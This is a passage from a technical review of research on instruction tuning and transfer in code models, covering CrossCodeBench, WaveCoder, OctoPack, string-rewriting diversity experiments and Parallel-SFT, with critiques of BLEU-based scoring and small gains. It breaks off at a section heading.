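In *CrossCodeBench*, Niu, Li and colleagues (2023) applied the held-out design of FLAN and Super-NaturalInstructions to code. They tuned models on up to 215 coding tasks and tested them on kinds of task left out of the tuning. On bug fixing, their best model closed 65% of the gap to in-domain training when its prompt included four worked examples, but only 16% when it included just a short description of the task. With just the description, it also did worse than a shortcut that uses no model on three of the five other kinds of task.

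The models tested are small and old. The main one is CodeT5, a code model that Salesforce introduced in 2021. The version tested has 770 million parameters, compared with 12 billion for the largest Codex. The second, PLBART, is also a code model from 2021. The third, Tk-Instruct, had already been tuned on the text tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions. Niu and colleagues also wanted to test GPT-3, but OpenAI had not approved their request for access.

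### Tasks and splits

Niu and colleagues gathered 66 public datasets covering 18 programming languages and divided them into 216 tasks. They count a task as one purpose paired with one dataset, so fixing bugs in two datasets makes two tasks. Tasks with the same purpose form one of 28 categories, which are grouped into seven types by the form of their inputs and outputs. Bug fixing, for example, is in the "rewrite" sub-type of the generation type. The only other category in that sub-type is mutant generation, which means putting an artificial bug into working code. Of the 216 tasks, 94 are translation from one programming language to another, so the collection is less varied than one might expect from the number of tasks.

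For each task, graduate students wrote a description of three or four words, a definition of about 26 words, and four correct and four incorrect worked examples. One task has the description "Detect swapped operands". According to its definition, the model is given a function and must answer "Swapped operands" if the operands of an operator such as minus are the wrong way round, and "Correct" otherwise.

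The ten splits hold out six groups of tasks. Four of the groups have two training sets each, one limited to tasks of the same type and one containing everything else.

| Held-out group | Held-out tasks | Training tasks, same type only | Training tasks, all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | 9 | 44 | 207 |
| Clone detection (do two pieces of code do the same thing?) | 1 | 20 | 215 |
| Classification with more than two labels | 4 | 17 | 212 |
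| Code-to-text generation, such as commit messages | 2 | 51 | 214 |
| Translation between programming languages | 94 | – | 122 |
| Answering questions about code | 2 | – | 214 |

Niu and colleagues made sure that no training task came from the same dataset as a test task, and used a separate tool to search for duplicated code. They used at most 10,000 training examples and 500 test examples per task. They also averaged results over three runs with different random seeds, which many later studies have not done.

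### How much of the gap CodeT5 closed

These are CodeT5's scores after tuning on all the other tasks. Classification scores are exact match and the rest are BLEU. The shortcut is whichever works better, copying the test input (bug fixing and translation) or copying the answer of a worked example (the other tasks). The last two columns give the share of the gap between the shortcut and in-domain training that CodeT5 closed.

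| Unseen tasks | Shortcut | Description only | Definition and four examples | In-domain training | Gap closed, description only | Gap closed, definition and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | 40.51 | 45.85 | 61.89 | 73.41 | 16% | 65% |
| Translation | 45.44 | 43.24 | 52.05 | 72.26 | −8% | 25% |
| Clone detection | 50.00 | 18.80 | 56.33 | 78.49 | −110% | 22% |
| Question answering | 3.29 | 9.12 | 17.95 | 37.46 | 17% | 43% |
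| Code-to-text | 2.52 | 6.44 | 15.40 | 28.11 | 15% | 50% |
| More than two labels | 10.75 | 1.95 | 15.95 | 63.23 | −17% | 10% |

With the fuller prompt, CodeT5 beat the copying shortcut on every group, so it had learned something beyond copying from the other tasks. Code-to-text is a fairly easy case because the training set still contained 34 code-summarization tasks.

The table does not show how much of this came from tuning, because Niu and colleagues did not test CodeT5 untuned. Only Tk-Instruct has scores from before and after tuning on code tasks. Its score rose from 29.9 to 57.5 on bug fixing and from 17.3 to 45.5 on translation. Model size does not explain the rise, since the version tested before tuning had 3 billion parameters and the tuned one was apparently smaller. But before tuning, Tk-Instruct did far worse than copying the input on both groups of tasks, and its 28-point gain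 on translation only brought it level with copying.

### Four worked examples in the "instruction" condition

In their best-performing condition, which Niu and colleagues call learning from instructions, each training prompt contained the task definition and two worked examples, and each test prompt contained the definition and four. They did not update the model's weights on the unseen task, but the four examples make this a few-shot test, although the name could suggest a zero-shot test like FLAN's.

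Only the condition that provides the description alone is truly zero-shot, and its results are poor. On translation, CodeT5 scored two points lower than simply copying the input would have. On clone detection, it scored 18.8%, while random guessing would have scored 50% and always giving the more common answer would have scored at least 50%.

On bug fixing, CodeT5 scored 45.9 with the description alone and 48.9, 51.3, 54.3 and 56.9 with one, two, three and four examples. Replacing the description with the full definition raised the score to 61.9, so roughly two thirds of the 16-point gain came with the examples. But on clone detection, four examples added only 11 points, and the definition, which names the permitted answers, added another 26.

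Niu and colleagues did not test prompts with a definition but no examples, the closest condition to how people use a coding assistant. A description of three or four words is a harder test than a full definition. FLAN's templates were complete requests, and the Super-NaturalInstructions model did much better with a definition than with a task's name alone. Given only a definition, CodeT5 would probably have scored between the two columns of the table, but these data don't show where.

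### Which training tasks helped with bug fixing

Niu and colleagues then kept bug fixing as the target task and changed what CodeT5 trained on, using the fuller prompt throughout. The task counts below come from their category counts, and the maximum number of examples comes from the cap of 10,000 per task.

| Training tasks | Tasks | Examples, at most | BLEU on bug fixing | Compared with copying the input |
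|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant generation, the closest task | 1 | 10,000 | 43.41 | +2.9 |
| Other generation tasks, without mutant generation | 43 | 430,000 | 28.22 | −12.3 |
| All generation tasks | 44 | 440,000 | 48.33 | +7.8 |
| The six other types only | 163 | 1,630,000 | 53.74 | +13.2 |
| Everything except mutant generation | 206 | 2,060,000 | 57.13 | +16.6 |
| Everything | 207 | 2,070,000 | 61.89 | +21.4 |

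CrossCodeBench concludes that the amount of training data matters more than whether it comes from the same type of task, chiefly because training on the six other types gave better results than training on all the generation tasks together. The table only partly supports this. Training on all 43 generation tasks used up to 43 times as much data as training on mutant generation alone, but scored 15 points lower.

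Relatedness to the target task clearly has some effect. Adding mutant generation to the other 43 generation tasks raised the score by 20 points, although mutant generation made up only about 2% of the training examples. When Niu and colleagues added it to the other 206 tasks, the score rose by just under five points. So a closely related task helps most when the rest of the training data contain nothing similar.

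Mutant generation may teach a model little more than copying, though. Its data come from bug-fixing commits, and the task is close to bug fixing in reverse, since the model reads a function and rewrites it with a small change. A model that only copied its input nearly unchanged would score about 40 on bug fixing, and the model tuned on mutant generation alone scored 43. The model tuned on the remaining generation tasks scored well below 40. Most of those tasks turn a description into code, so they give no practice in copying an input.

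This also complicates the good result from "unrelated" types. Of the 163 tasks in that row, 94 are translation tasks, in which the model reads one program and writes another, and copying the input already scores 45. Translation and bug fixing are different types in the benchmark, but translation is probably better practice for bug fixing than writing code from an English sentence is.

The effects of the number of tasks and the amount of data cannot be separated here, because the cap makes both rise together. Niu and colleagues did not tune on the 163 tasks with about 2,600 examples each, which would have matched the amount of data in the 43 generation tasks and shown whether variety alone produces the gain. The kinds of task would still differ in that comparison, so a clean test would draw its smaller and larger sets from the same mix of types.

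### Examples per task and model size

In a separate experiment, Niu and colleagues held out translation, kept the 122 training tasks fixed and varied the cap from 500 to 20,000 examples per task. CodeT5 improved up to a cap of about 10,000. At 20,000, its BLEU score fell significantly, while its ROUGE-L score kept rising slightly, within the range of error. If extra examples of the same tasks stop helping beyond a cap of about 10,000, the gains from adding whole types of task to the bug-fixing mix, where the cap was always 10,000, more likely reflect variety than volume. This evidence is suggestive at best because the two experiments have different target tasks.

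The ceiling on useful examples per task is much higher than in the text experiments, where Super-NaturalInstructions models stopped improving at about 64. Those models trained on 757 tasks instead of 122, and additional examples may matter more when there are fewer tasks. CodeT5 also had no earlier training in following instructions.

For both CodeT5 and Tk-Instruct, larger models scored higher at every size tested, and scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. The results showed no sign of FLAN's size threshold, although all these models fall below it. The trend is no basis for predicting the scores of models a hundred times larger.

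### Answers outside the permitted labels

Results were worst on classification tasks. When Niu and colleagues tuned CodeT5 only on the 20 other classification tasks, it answered 20.9% of clone detection questions correctly, even with the definition and four examples in the prompt. They found that the model often answered with words that were not among the permitted labels. Their method did not prevent this because the labels appeared only as ordinary text in the prompt.

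This problem, which Kung and Peng measured in T0, makes the low scores weak evidence of whether the model can recognize clones. If CodeT5's valid answers were no better than guesses, a score of 18.8% would mean it gave a valid answer about 38% of the time. Forcing the model to choose among the labels would have separated its ability to recognize clones from its ability to give a valid answer, as it did for T0.

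Tuning on all 215 other tasks raised the score to 56.3%. With 500 questions, that is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 6.3 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Tuning on all task types also did better on the four tasks with more than two labels, scoring 16.0% against 5.6% for tuning on other classification tasks alone. It seems odd that translation and summarization data should help a model classify when other classification tasks did not. A model tuned on only a few sets of labels may learn to repeat those labels, while one tuned on many kinds of output must use the prompt to determine the required output.

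Training on other tasks can help classification more directly when the model also trains on the target task. In *Generalization-Enhanced Code Vulnerability Detection via Multi-Task Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024), removing the additional tasks from a vulnerability detector's training lowered its scores by a relative 9.3%. The detector had learned its permitted answers from the target task itself, so this result doesn't measure transfer to unseen tasks.

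### What the overlap scores leave unproved

Outside classification, every CrossCodeBench score measures how closely the output resembles a reference answer. Niu and colleagues ran none of the generated programs, so the 65% for bug fixing is a share of a gap in those scores, and the number of bugs the models fixed is unknown.

In bug repair, code can get a high BLEU score without fixing the bug. On one of the two repair datasets in *CodeXGLUE*, a 2021 collection of coding benchmarks, copying the faulty code scores 78.06 BLEU and fixes nothing. A trained model scores slightly lower, at 77.42, but reproduces the developer's fix exactly in 16.4% of cases. *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5* (2023) reports the same pattern on its own data, where copying scores 90.80 BLEU and beats one of the trained models.

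Copying the question scores only 40.5 on CrossCodeBench's nine bug-fixing tasks, so the question and answer must differ more in at least some of them. This leaves more room for real repairs to raise the score, but a model could also gain by learning the answer's layout from the four examples, without repairing anything.

The references are imperfect. *Syntax Is Not Enough* (2025) notes that roughly 15% of the examples in the larger *CodeXGLUE* repair dataset change only whitespace or formatting, and that some supposed fixes are refactorings, which reorganize code without correcting it.

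For translation, the best evidence on overlap comes from decompilation, the recovery of higher-level code from a compiled program. In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) had a Meta model decompile 1,024 randomly generated programs and ran the results. Correlations between overlap scores and correct behaviour ranged from −0.13 to 0.35. For programs compiled without optimization, working and faulty outputs had the same average score on standard BLEU. Overlap may be a better guide for Java-to-C# translation, but a gain of six or seven BLEU points over copying is not enough to show that more translations work.

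CrossCodeBench's two overlap measures, BLEU and ROUGE-L, sometimes give different results. CodeT5 closed 65% of the bug-fixing gap by BLEU and 80% by ROUGE-L. Giving PLBART one worked example instead of none on the same tasks lowered its BLEU score by six points but raised its ROUGE-L score by four.

### Held-out tasks with larger models and test execution

No published study appears to have repeated the design at similar breadth with modern models and tests that run the code. The two closest experiments have only four tasks each.

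Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *WaveCoder*, tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on about 20,000 examples of writing, summarizing, repairing and translating code. They then repeated the tuning with one task left out at a time. To score explanations by running code, the benchmark has the model write a function again from its own explanation. There was no translation test. The scores are pass@1:

| Task left out | Base model | Tuned on the other three tasks | Tuned on all four |
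|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 29.0 | 15.7 | 49.4 |
| Summarization, tested as explanation | 34.6 | 28.4 | 41.3 |
| Writing code | 49.4 | 53.6 | 64.0 |

Yu and colleagues say the tasks promote one another, because leaving one out generally lowered the scores on the others as well. Compared with the base model, however, transfer was negative on two of the three unseen tasks, and strongly negative on repair. Scores for writing code rose by about four points, a gain too small to be conclusive on HumanEval.

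Tuning does not always cause the collapse on repair. The same base model scored 45.2 on repair after tuning on CodeAlpaca, a general set of 20,000 coding instructions, though that set may well include requests to fix code. The model tuned without repair examples may have learned to summarize or translate any function in its prompt, but Yu and colleagues did not investigate this.

Newer models did better in Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ASTOR*, who used reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning. They trained two models on one task at a time and tested each on all four. These are the pass@1 scores for writing code, on the Python part of a benchmark named Aider-Polyglot:

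| Trained only on | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (base model) | 24.4 | 38.5 |
| Writing unit tests | 36.3 | 45.2 |
| Predicting a function's inputs and outputs | 31.1 | 43.0 |
| Writing commit messages | 19.3 | 40.7 |
| Writing code | 40.7 | 50.4 |

Training on unit tests closed 73% of the gap to in-domain training for the first model and 56% for the second. The order fits the idea that transfer depends on how related the tasks are, since a unit test is code that runs, while a commit message is a line of English.

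Some of the other transfer in the same experiment seems to come from better formatting. Training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on commit messages raised its accuracy at predicting a function's output from 41.0% to 50.8%, close to the 53.5% it reached when trained on input and output prediction. A model can hardly learn to trace a program's execution from commit messages. But every task partly rewarded answering in the required format, and that habit would carry over to all four tests.

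Neither experiment can settle the question CrossCodeBench left open, because both used at most three training tasks and no model above 8 billion parameters. Later work with coding agents and repair models also has mixed results. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports strong gains on the task a model was trained on but no consistent gains on others. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) reports transfer to several real-world coding benchmarks from training tasks that its developers chose to encourage transfer.

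## Varied instructions, from string rewriting to code generation

In CrossCodeBench, the number of training tasks and the amount of training data rose together, so nobody could tell which helped. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, separated the two by using letter-string rewriting tasks simple enough to produce in any number. They trained small models on a fixed total number of examples and varied how many different rewriting rules the examples covered. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on new rules, while models trained on 1,000 or more succeeded.

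The same researchers extended the work to code models that year in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* and *ONLY-IF*. Replacing a tenth of the code examples in a tuning set with general instructions raised average scores by about three points. The string-rewriting result is clear, but the gain on code is small enough that it could be noise.

### Rewriting strings by rule

Each training example contains a rule, which serves as the instruction, and a string, which serves as the input. Given the rule `aa → bac`, for instance, the model must find the leftmost `aa` and replace it with `bac`. In the string `caaba`, the match starts at the second letter, so the answer is `cbacba`.

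Zhang and colleagues took the task from Markov algorithms, a model of computation from the 1950s. A Markov algorithm is an ordered list of such rules. At each step, it applies the first rule on the list that matches anything, at the leftmost match, and it repeats this until no rule matches or a special rule ends the process. A list with the single rule `ba → ab` sorts a string of a's and b's into alphabetical order:

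```
bba → bab → abb
```

The leftmost `ba` starts at the second letter in the first step and at the first letter in the second, after which no `ba` is left. Longer lists of rules can do more, such as one in *ONLY-IF* that uses five rules to append a string's mirror image, turning `abb` into `abbbba` in eleven rewrites. Any computation that finishes can be written as a list of this kind, so the researchers consider the task a good stand-in for instructions in general. But their models performed only one rewrite per question, and a model that does one step correctly won't necessarily do thousands in a row correctly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reliability over many rewrites is a practical difficulty.

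### How many rules a model needs

The models were very small versions of GPT-2, with six layers, and started from random weights. Each trained on a million examples, which gave 5,000 examples per rule when there were 200 rules and ten per rule when there were 100,000. The test used 100,000 examples with rules that were not in the training data.

No model trained on fewer than 300 rules could apply new ones, however many examples of each rule it had seen, while every model trained on at least 1,000 rules could. The ability appeared abruptly, at around 400 rules according to one statement in the papers and around 500 according to another.

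A likely explanation is that a model trained on only a few rules can memorize them without using the rule given in the prompt. With thousands of rules, memorizing them all becomes harder than following the prompt. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) supports this with a different task, a puzzle in which the model moves boxes around a grid. The standard training prompts always named the four moves "Up", "Down", "Left" and "Right". When the researchers replaced these names with random words in each example and defined them in the prompt, the tuned model did much better on prompts with unfamiliar wording.

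In a second version of the string task, between 10% and 50% of the examples had a rule that matched nothing, and the right answer was the unchanged string. Models trained on few rules copied every string, so they were correct only when the rule did not apply, much as a repair model might return the buggy program unchanged. Models trained on more than about 400 rules handled both cases.

### Narrow rules, uneven data and narrow inputs

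Training on many rules was not enough if the rules were all of one type. Zhang and colleagues restricted both sides of each rule to one of three patterns: repeated letters (`aaabbbccc`), repeated sequences (`abcabc`) or mirrored sequences (`abccbaabc`). A model trained on one pattern could apply new rules with the same pattern and the same number of repetitions. On rules with fewer repetitions, or with no pattern, its accuracy was zero. Combining repeated letters with repeated sequences did not help. Only models trained on all three patterns succeeded on less restricted rules, and they needed more rules to do so. Training on 500 rules was not enough, but training on 5,000 gave high accuracy.

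Uneven data had a milder effect. In one experiment, a few rules accounted for most of the million examples. With 1,000 rules, accuracy dropped steeply once the distribution became too uneven, presumably because the model saw too few examples of most rules to learn from them. With 10,000 rules or more, accuracy hardly dropped. Real instruction sets are often uneven. CrossCodeBench, for example, has a disproportionate number of translation tasks.

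The inputs mattered too. The model must replace only the leftmost match, and in the test strings the target appeared anywhere from one to twenty times. The table gives accuracy on new rules for models that trained on strings with a fixed number of matches and for models that trained on a mixture:

| Matches per training string | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
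| 1 | 0% | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 71% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 59% | 84% |
| 20 | 0% | 7% | 28% | 73% |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0% | 62% | 94% | 94% |

A model trained on 1,000 rules with varied strings did better than any model trained on 2,000 rules with uniform strings. The threshold of about 500 rules is therefore specific to one setup. It changes with the inputs and rises when the training rules are narrower than the test rules.

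### From toy rules to pretrained models

These experiments show that, for one simple operation and a fixed number of examples, training on more rules works better than training on more examples per rule. This agrees with FLAN's gains from added task clusters, and the evidence is cleaner because the amount of data stays the same. It is less certain how far the result applies to coding, because every rule calls for the same find-and-replace operation, so a new rule resembles a new programming problem more than a new category of task. The models were also trained from scratch, whereas a code model has already learned a great deal from GitHub.

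Because most pretrained models can already replace strings accurately, Zhang and colleagues needed harder tasks to test one. They had Llama-2-7B replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the replacement by shifting its letters along the alphabet. With few different instructions among the 40,000 training examples, the model learned only to return a sentence unchanged when nothing needed replacing. With more instructions, it also learned to replace and encrypt new words. In *ONLY-IF*, they tuned Mistral-7B to apply algebraic rules such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) to longer expressions. The model had to recognize, for example, that in (2x + 5)² − (3y − 6)², a stands for 2x + 5 and b for 3y − 6. With the number of examples fixed at 50,000, training on more rules again improved accuracy on unseen ones.

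The closest equivalent in programming is linting, the checking of code against conventions. Naik, Baghel and colleagues (2025), in *MetaLint*, gave a model a written description of one convention, with examples, and asked it to list the lines of a file that broke it. They tuned Qwen3-4B on about 53,000 examples covering only 50 conventions, then tested it on familiar and unfamiliar ones. The scores are F-scores, which combine the share of reported violations that are real with the share of real violations that the model reports:

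| Training | Conventions seen in training | Similar conventions | Different conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 21.7 | 33.5 | 37.6 |
| SFT | 82.8 | 37.5 | 39.0 |
| SFT, then preference training | 83.4 | 77.9 | 77.9 |

In the SFT row, the score rose 61 points on familiar conventions and hardly at all on different ones, which looks like the result of training a string model on too few rules. Preference training with the same 50 conventions removed most of this difference (bottom row). In this method, the model learns from pairs of its own answers, one of which agrees better with an automatic checker. A small number of rules can evidently be enough for a pretrained model if the training method is right. On a separate set of harder conventions that automatic checkers cannot detect, SFT alone lowered the score from 25.9 to 13.8, while adding preference training raised it to 70.4.

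### Replacing code examples with general instructions

Zhang and colleagues tested variety on real code models by sampling 20,000 tasks from OSS-Instruct, a set of about 75,000 coding tasks that another team generated from snippets of open-source code (*Efficient Code LLM Training via Distribution-Consistent and Diversity-Aware Data Selection*, 2025). They replaced between 1,000 and 5,000 of the sampled tasks with examples from Alpaca, a set of general requests, then tuned the base models DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and CodeQwen-7B on each mix.

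The benchmarks were HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of short Python problems, each in its original version and in a stricter version with more tests per problem. The table gives pass@1 on the original versions and the average over all four:

| General examples out of 20,000 | DeepSeek-Coder: HumanEval | MBPP | Average of four | CodeQwen: HumanEval | MBPP | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
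| 0 | 62.2 | 75.7 | 64.2 | 65.9 | 73.7 | 65.4 |
| 1,000 | 67.1 | 75.7 | 66.2 | 67.7 | 75.9 | 67.2 |
| 2,000 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 67.1 | 69.5 | 76.4 | 68.1 |
| 3,000 | 64.6 | 76.4 | 66.2 | 68.3 | 76.7 | 67.9 |
| 4,000 | 65.2 | 76.7 | 66.0 | 65.2 | 76.7 | 66.0 |
| 5,000 | 64.6 | 73.9 | 64.5 | 67.1 | 75.2 | 66.9 |

Both models did best with 2,000 general examples, which raised their averages by 2.9 and 2.7 points. With 5,000, DeepSeek-Coder was almost back to its starting average, while CodeQwen kept about half of its gain. In the row for 4,000, the two models have identical scores on both benchmarks shown here and on both stricter versions, so one set of numbers is probably a copying error.

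Zhang and colleagues also tried splitting the general examples between Alpaca and a set of step-by-step reasoning problems. For CodeQwen, this raised the average from 68.1 to 68.5 with 2,000 general examples in total, but lowered it from 67.9 to 67.1 with 3,000.

They then repeated the comparison with 75,000 examples and DeepSeek-Coder. Training on code alone gave an average score of 66.4. The best mix, which included 1,250 Alpaca examples and 1,250 reasoning problems, averaged 68.4, while including 7,500 of each gave 65.9. The best share of general data was 10% in the smaller set and about 3% in the larger one, but neighbouring mixes scored so similarly that neither figure is a reliable guide for assembling a training set.

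### Whether the gains exceed the noise

DeepSeek-Coder's improvement came almost entirely from HumanEval, where it solved ten more of the 164 problems (6.1 points) when trained on the best mix than when trained on code alone. CodeQwen solved six more (3.6 points). Zhang and colleagues drew one answer per problem, and in a paired comparison of that kind, a difference on HumanEval must be about eight points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The stricter version of HumanEval uses the same problems, so its similar gains are not independent support. Choosing the best of five mixes also makes the improvement look larger than it is.

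The best evidence for a real effect is that 20 of the 21 mixes that included general data had a higher average than code alone, across both models and both data sizes. But those 21 comparisons share only three code-only baselines, and a baseline that scored low by chance would make every mix compared with it look good. In the 75,000-example comparison, the baseline was apparently Magicoder-DS, which another team had trained, so differences in training settings could also have contributed. Tuning each code-only model several times with different random seeds would have been more informative than trying more mixes.

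Even if the effect is real, it may provide little evidence about unseen tasks. All the mixes consist mainly of requests to write code, and both benchmarks test writing code. The experiment therefore measures whether general data help with new problems in a task that the model also trains on.

It also lacks a control that uses 18,000 code examples without replacing the 2,000 removed. Later code examples may add so little that removing 2,000 doesn't hurt performance. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tuned StarCoder, an open model with about 16 billion parameters, on their mixed coding data. Its HumanEval score rose from 33.6% to 44.9% with the first 1,000 examples, and another 19,000 raised it only to 50.5%.

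Another experiment in *ONLY-IF* suggests that general data mostly improve how exactly a model follows instructions, and do much less for mathematics, code and knowledge. Zhang and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B on 20,000 problems in mathematics, code and logic, then replaced half of them with examples from OpenOrca, a broad instruction dataset. The average score over a range of benchmarks rose from 39.1 to 44.9, but only from 47.3 to 49.0 when the benchmark for exact instruction-following was excluded. With 60,000 examples, 20,000 of them from OpenOrca, that second average was slightly lower than with no general data.

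Later studies have varied the code data themselves. *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025) compares two sets of 5,000 coding problems, one varied and one of very similar problems. Tuning on the varied set gave 56.7% on HumanEval, compared with 50.0% for the similar set. The difference is again a little too small to be clear. The similar problems also came from the data before duplicates were removed, so the result may reflect the harm of near-copies as much as the value of variety.

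*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) kept the problems the same and increased the number of different correct solutions to each from one to two or five. Average pass@1 improved in both cases. Varied answers can apparently help even when the instructions don't change, although the extra solutions presumably also added training data.

The largest difference comes from pretraining. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) reports 46.3% on HumanEval after one pass over a mixture of several kinds of code data, compared with 35.4% and 31.1% after five passes over a single kind. This supports the general idea that variety helps more than repetition, but the paper does not test instruction fine-tuning.

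### OctoPack and three kinds of coding task

Unlike the mixing experiments, *OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on coding tasks that some of its tuning sets hardly covered. The researchers tuned StarCoder on several instruction sets and tested each version on repairing, explaining and writing code.

Their own instruction dataset, CommitPackFT, comes from commits, the saved changes in a project's history. A commit pairs the code before and after a change with a message describing it, such as "Fix off-by-one error in pagination", and many of these messages read like instructions. The researchers collected four terabytes of single-file commits in 350 programming languages. They kept the two gigabytes whose messages most resembled instructions, partly by requiring each message to begin with a verb such as "add" or "fix". GPT-4 classified about a fifth of the Python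 commits in CommitPackFT as bug fixes.

For testing, they extended HumanEval to three tasks in six languages and named the collection HumanEvalPack. For repair, they put a bug into each of the 164 solutions by hand, and the model gets the faulty function together with its tests. For explanation, the model must rebuild a function from its own description, the test that Yu and colleagues later used. Writing code is the original HumanEval task. The table shows pass@1 in Python, averaged over 20 answers per problem:

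| Tuning data | Repair | Explanation | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 8.7 | 0.0 | 33.6 |
| Synthetic coding tasks | 23.6 | 0.6 | 43.0 |
| Dialogues, 2.5% with code | 23.1 | 34.5 | 46.4 |
| Dialogues and synthetic tasks | 24.9 | 28.7 | 46.2 |
| Dialogues and data from older code benchmarks | 28.4 | 28.4 | 45.0 |
| Dialogues and commits | 30.4 | 35.1 | 46.2 |

The third row shows that a model can improve at a task without matching training data. Tuning on ordinary dialogues, hardly any of which contained code, raised scores on all three coding tasks. The score for writing code rose by almost 13 points, about as much as with any of the sets that contained more code. If the particular coding examples had caused the gains, the five sets should have differed more. The gains probably come from something simpler that the sets share, such as practice in answering a request.

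How well the models explained code depended on the form of the answers in the tuning data. StarCoder scored zero on explanation because it replied with more code. Tuning on the synthetic tasks did not change this because their answers were also code, but the dialogues taught the model to answer in prose. The data from older benchmarks contained many short answers, and adding this data to the dialogues lowered the explanation score by six points. The form of the conversation can also matter. *CodeIF-Bench* (2025) reports that tuning on 6,500 single coding requests with answers did not substantially improve models on programming tasks that take several turns.

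Commits clearly helped only on repair. Adding them to the dialogues raised the repair score by seven points and left scores on the other two tasks almost unchanged. Muennighoff and colleagues attribute this to the bug fixes among the commits. But the older benchmark data raised the repair score by five points, so the advantage of commits was only two points. The researchers also did not tune a model on commits alone.

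### A repair ability that was already there

The base model could do much better on repair than its 8.7% score suggests. StarCoder's pretraining data included commits, formatted as the old code, the message and the new code, separated by special markers. When Muennighoff and colleagues presented the repair problems in that format, the untuned model solved 32.7% of the Python problems and averaged 30.5% across the six languages. OctoCoder, the model they tuned on dialogues and commits, scored 30.4% in Python and averaged 27.0% when given an ordinary request.

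Tuning therefore did not make StarCoder better at repair. It let users access the model's existing ability by asking in plain words, which is valuable, but changing the prompt instead worked slightly better. Easier access could also explain why tuning on dialogues raised the repair score without any repair examples. It less easily explains the gain in writing code, because the test of that skill already used the untuned model's natural format, a function to complete.

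This also helps to reconcile OctoPack with the negative transfer to repair that Yu and colleagues found in DeepSeek-Coder. StarCoder had a lot of room to improve in OctoPack's main comparison because the prompt suited it badly. DeepSeek-Coder started close to StarCoder's best score, so its score had further to fall. The difference in starting scores is at best a partial explanation, because the tuning data also differed.

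OctoCoder also outperformed StarCoder at writing code in the other five languages, but the gain ranged from 12.8 points in Go to 1.6 in Rust. The 5,000 commits used to tune it covered all six languages, so none was unseen. Muennighoff and colleagues cite BLOOMZ as evidence about unseen languages. This 176-billion-parameter model had no Go or Rust in its tuning data, yet it solved 8.4% of the writing problems in Go and 5.5% in Rust, which they interpret as generalization because random output would score zero. But BLOOMZ had seen both languages in pretraining, and we can't tell whether tuning on other languages helped without its untuned base model's score on the same problems.

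## Parallel-SFT and transfer between programming languages

BLOOMZ's few correct answers in Go and Rust do not show whether training in some programming languages helps a model write others. In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the task the same and changing only the language. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on contest problems in one language, then tested it in Go, PHP or Ruby. Training in the target language raised the model's score, while training in other languages helped little on average and sometimes lowered it.

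Fine-tuning the model first on equivalent programs in eight languages improved transfer. This earlier fine-tuning can therefore affect how far the gains from later training spread.

### Training in one language and testing in another

Wu and colleagues used 6,617 training problems and 377 test problems from Codeforces. Each problem describes the task in plain English, and its tests check only what a program prints for a given input, so the same problem works in any programming language. They ran RL separately in eleven languages: the three targets plus Python, C, C++, Java, C#, JavaScript, Bash and Lua. For each target, they compared training in that language with the average result of training in the other ten.

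Training in the target language raised pass@1 steadily in all three cases. Transfer from the other ten languages was slight on average and sometimes negative. Wu and colleagues plot only the averages, which could hide a few pairs that work well, such as Python to Ruby.

They started from the instruct version of Llama, which Meta had already tuned on human preferences. To check whether that tuning had limited transfer, they repeated the experiment from the base model, with SFT and RL in the same source language, and again found limited transfer.

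The failure is surprising because the hard part of a contest problem is usually the algorithm, which is the same in every programming language. Models fine-tuned on a task in one natural language often do well on the same task in another.

### Equivalent programs in eight languages

Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining data. Text corpora contain many translations. Wu and colleagues cite a finding that 0.34% of the pretraining data of PaLM, a Google model, contains parallel sentences, more than 30 million pairs in total. People also write about the same topics in every language. A code file, by contrast, almost always contains only one programming language, and programmers use different languages for different jobs, so a Python script for training a language model rarely has a counterpart in Ruby. A model may therefore never learn that two programs in different languages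 do the same thing.

The researchers' remedy, Parallel-SFT, supplies the missing translations during supervised fine-tuning. They took Python solutions from two collections of programming problems, excluding anything from Codeforces, and had a larger Meta model translate them. About 57% of the translations passed the problems' tests, and they discarded the rest. They then replaced the 142,000 coding examples in a general instruction dataset with the same number of programs from their own collection.

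They compared three ways of choosing those programs. All three mixes cover the same 3,111 problems, but they spread them differently. The figures per language follow from the totals:

| Mix | Languages | Problems in each language | Solutions per problem in each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source language only | 1 | 3,111 | about 46 |
| Parallel | 8 | 3,111 | about 6 |
| Non-parallel | 8 | about 390 | about 46 |

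The parallel mix has more languages than the first mix and also includes the same problem solved in several of them. The non-parallel mix is needed to separate the effects of these two differences. No problem in it appears in more than one language, so its advantage over the first mix can only come from the extra languages.

The control is imperfect because, in each language, the parallel mix has eight times as many different problems as the non-parallel mix, and the string-rewriting experiments showed that variety can matter more than the number of examples. One result suggests that this difference is unimportant here. Wu and colleagues took the models fine-tuned on the two eight-language mixes, trained each with 500 steps of RL in Python, and tested them in Python. The non-parallel model scored 12.47% and the parallel model 12.36%, so the extra Python problems in SFT gave no visible advantage.

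### Results on writing and judging code

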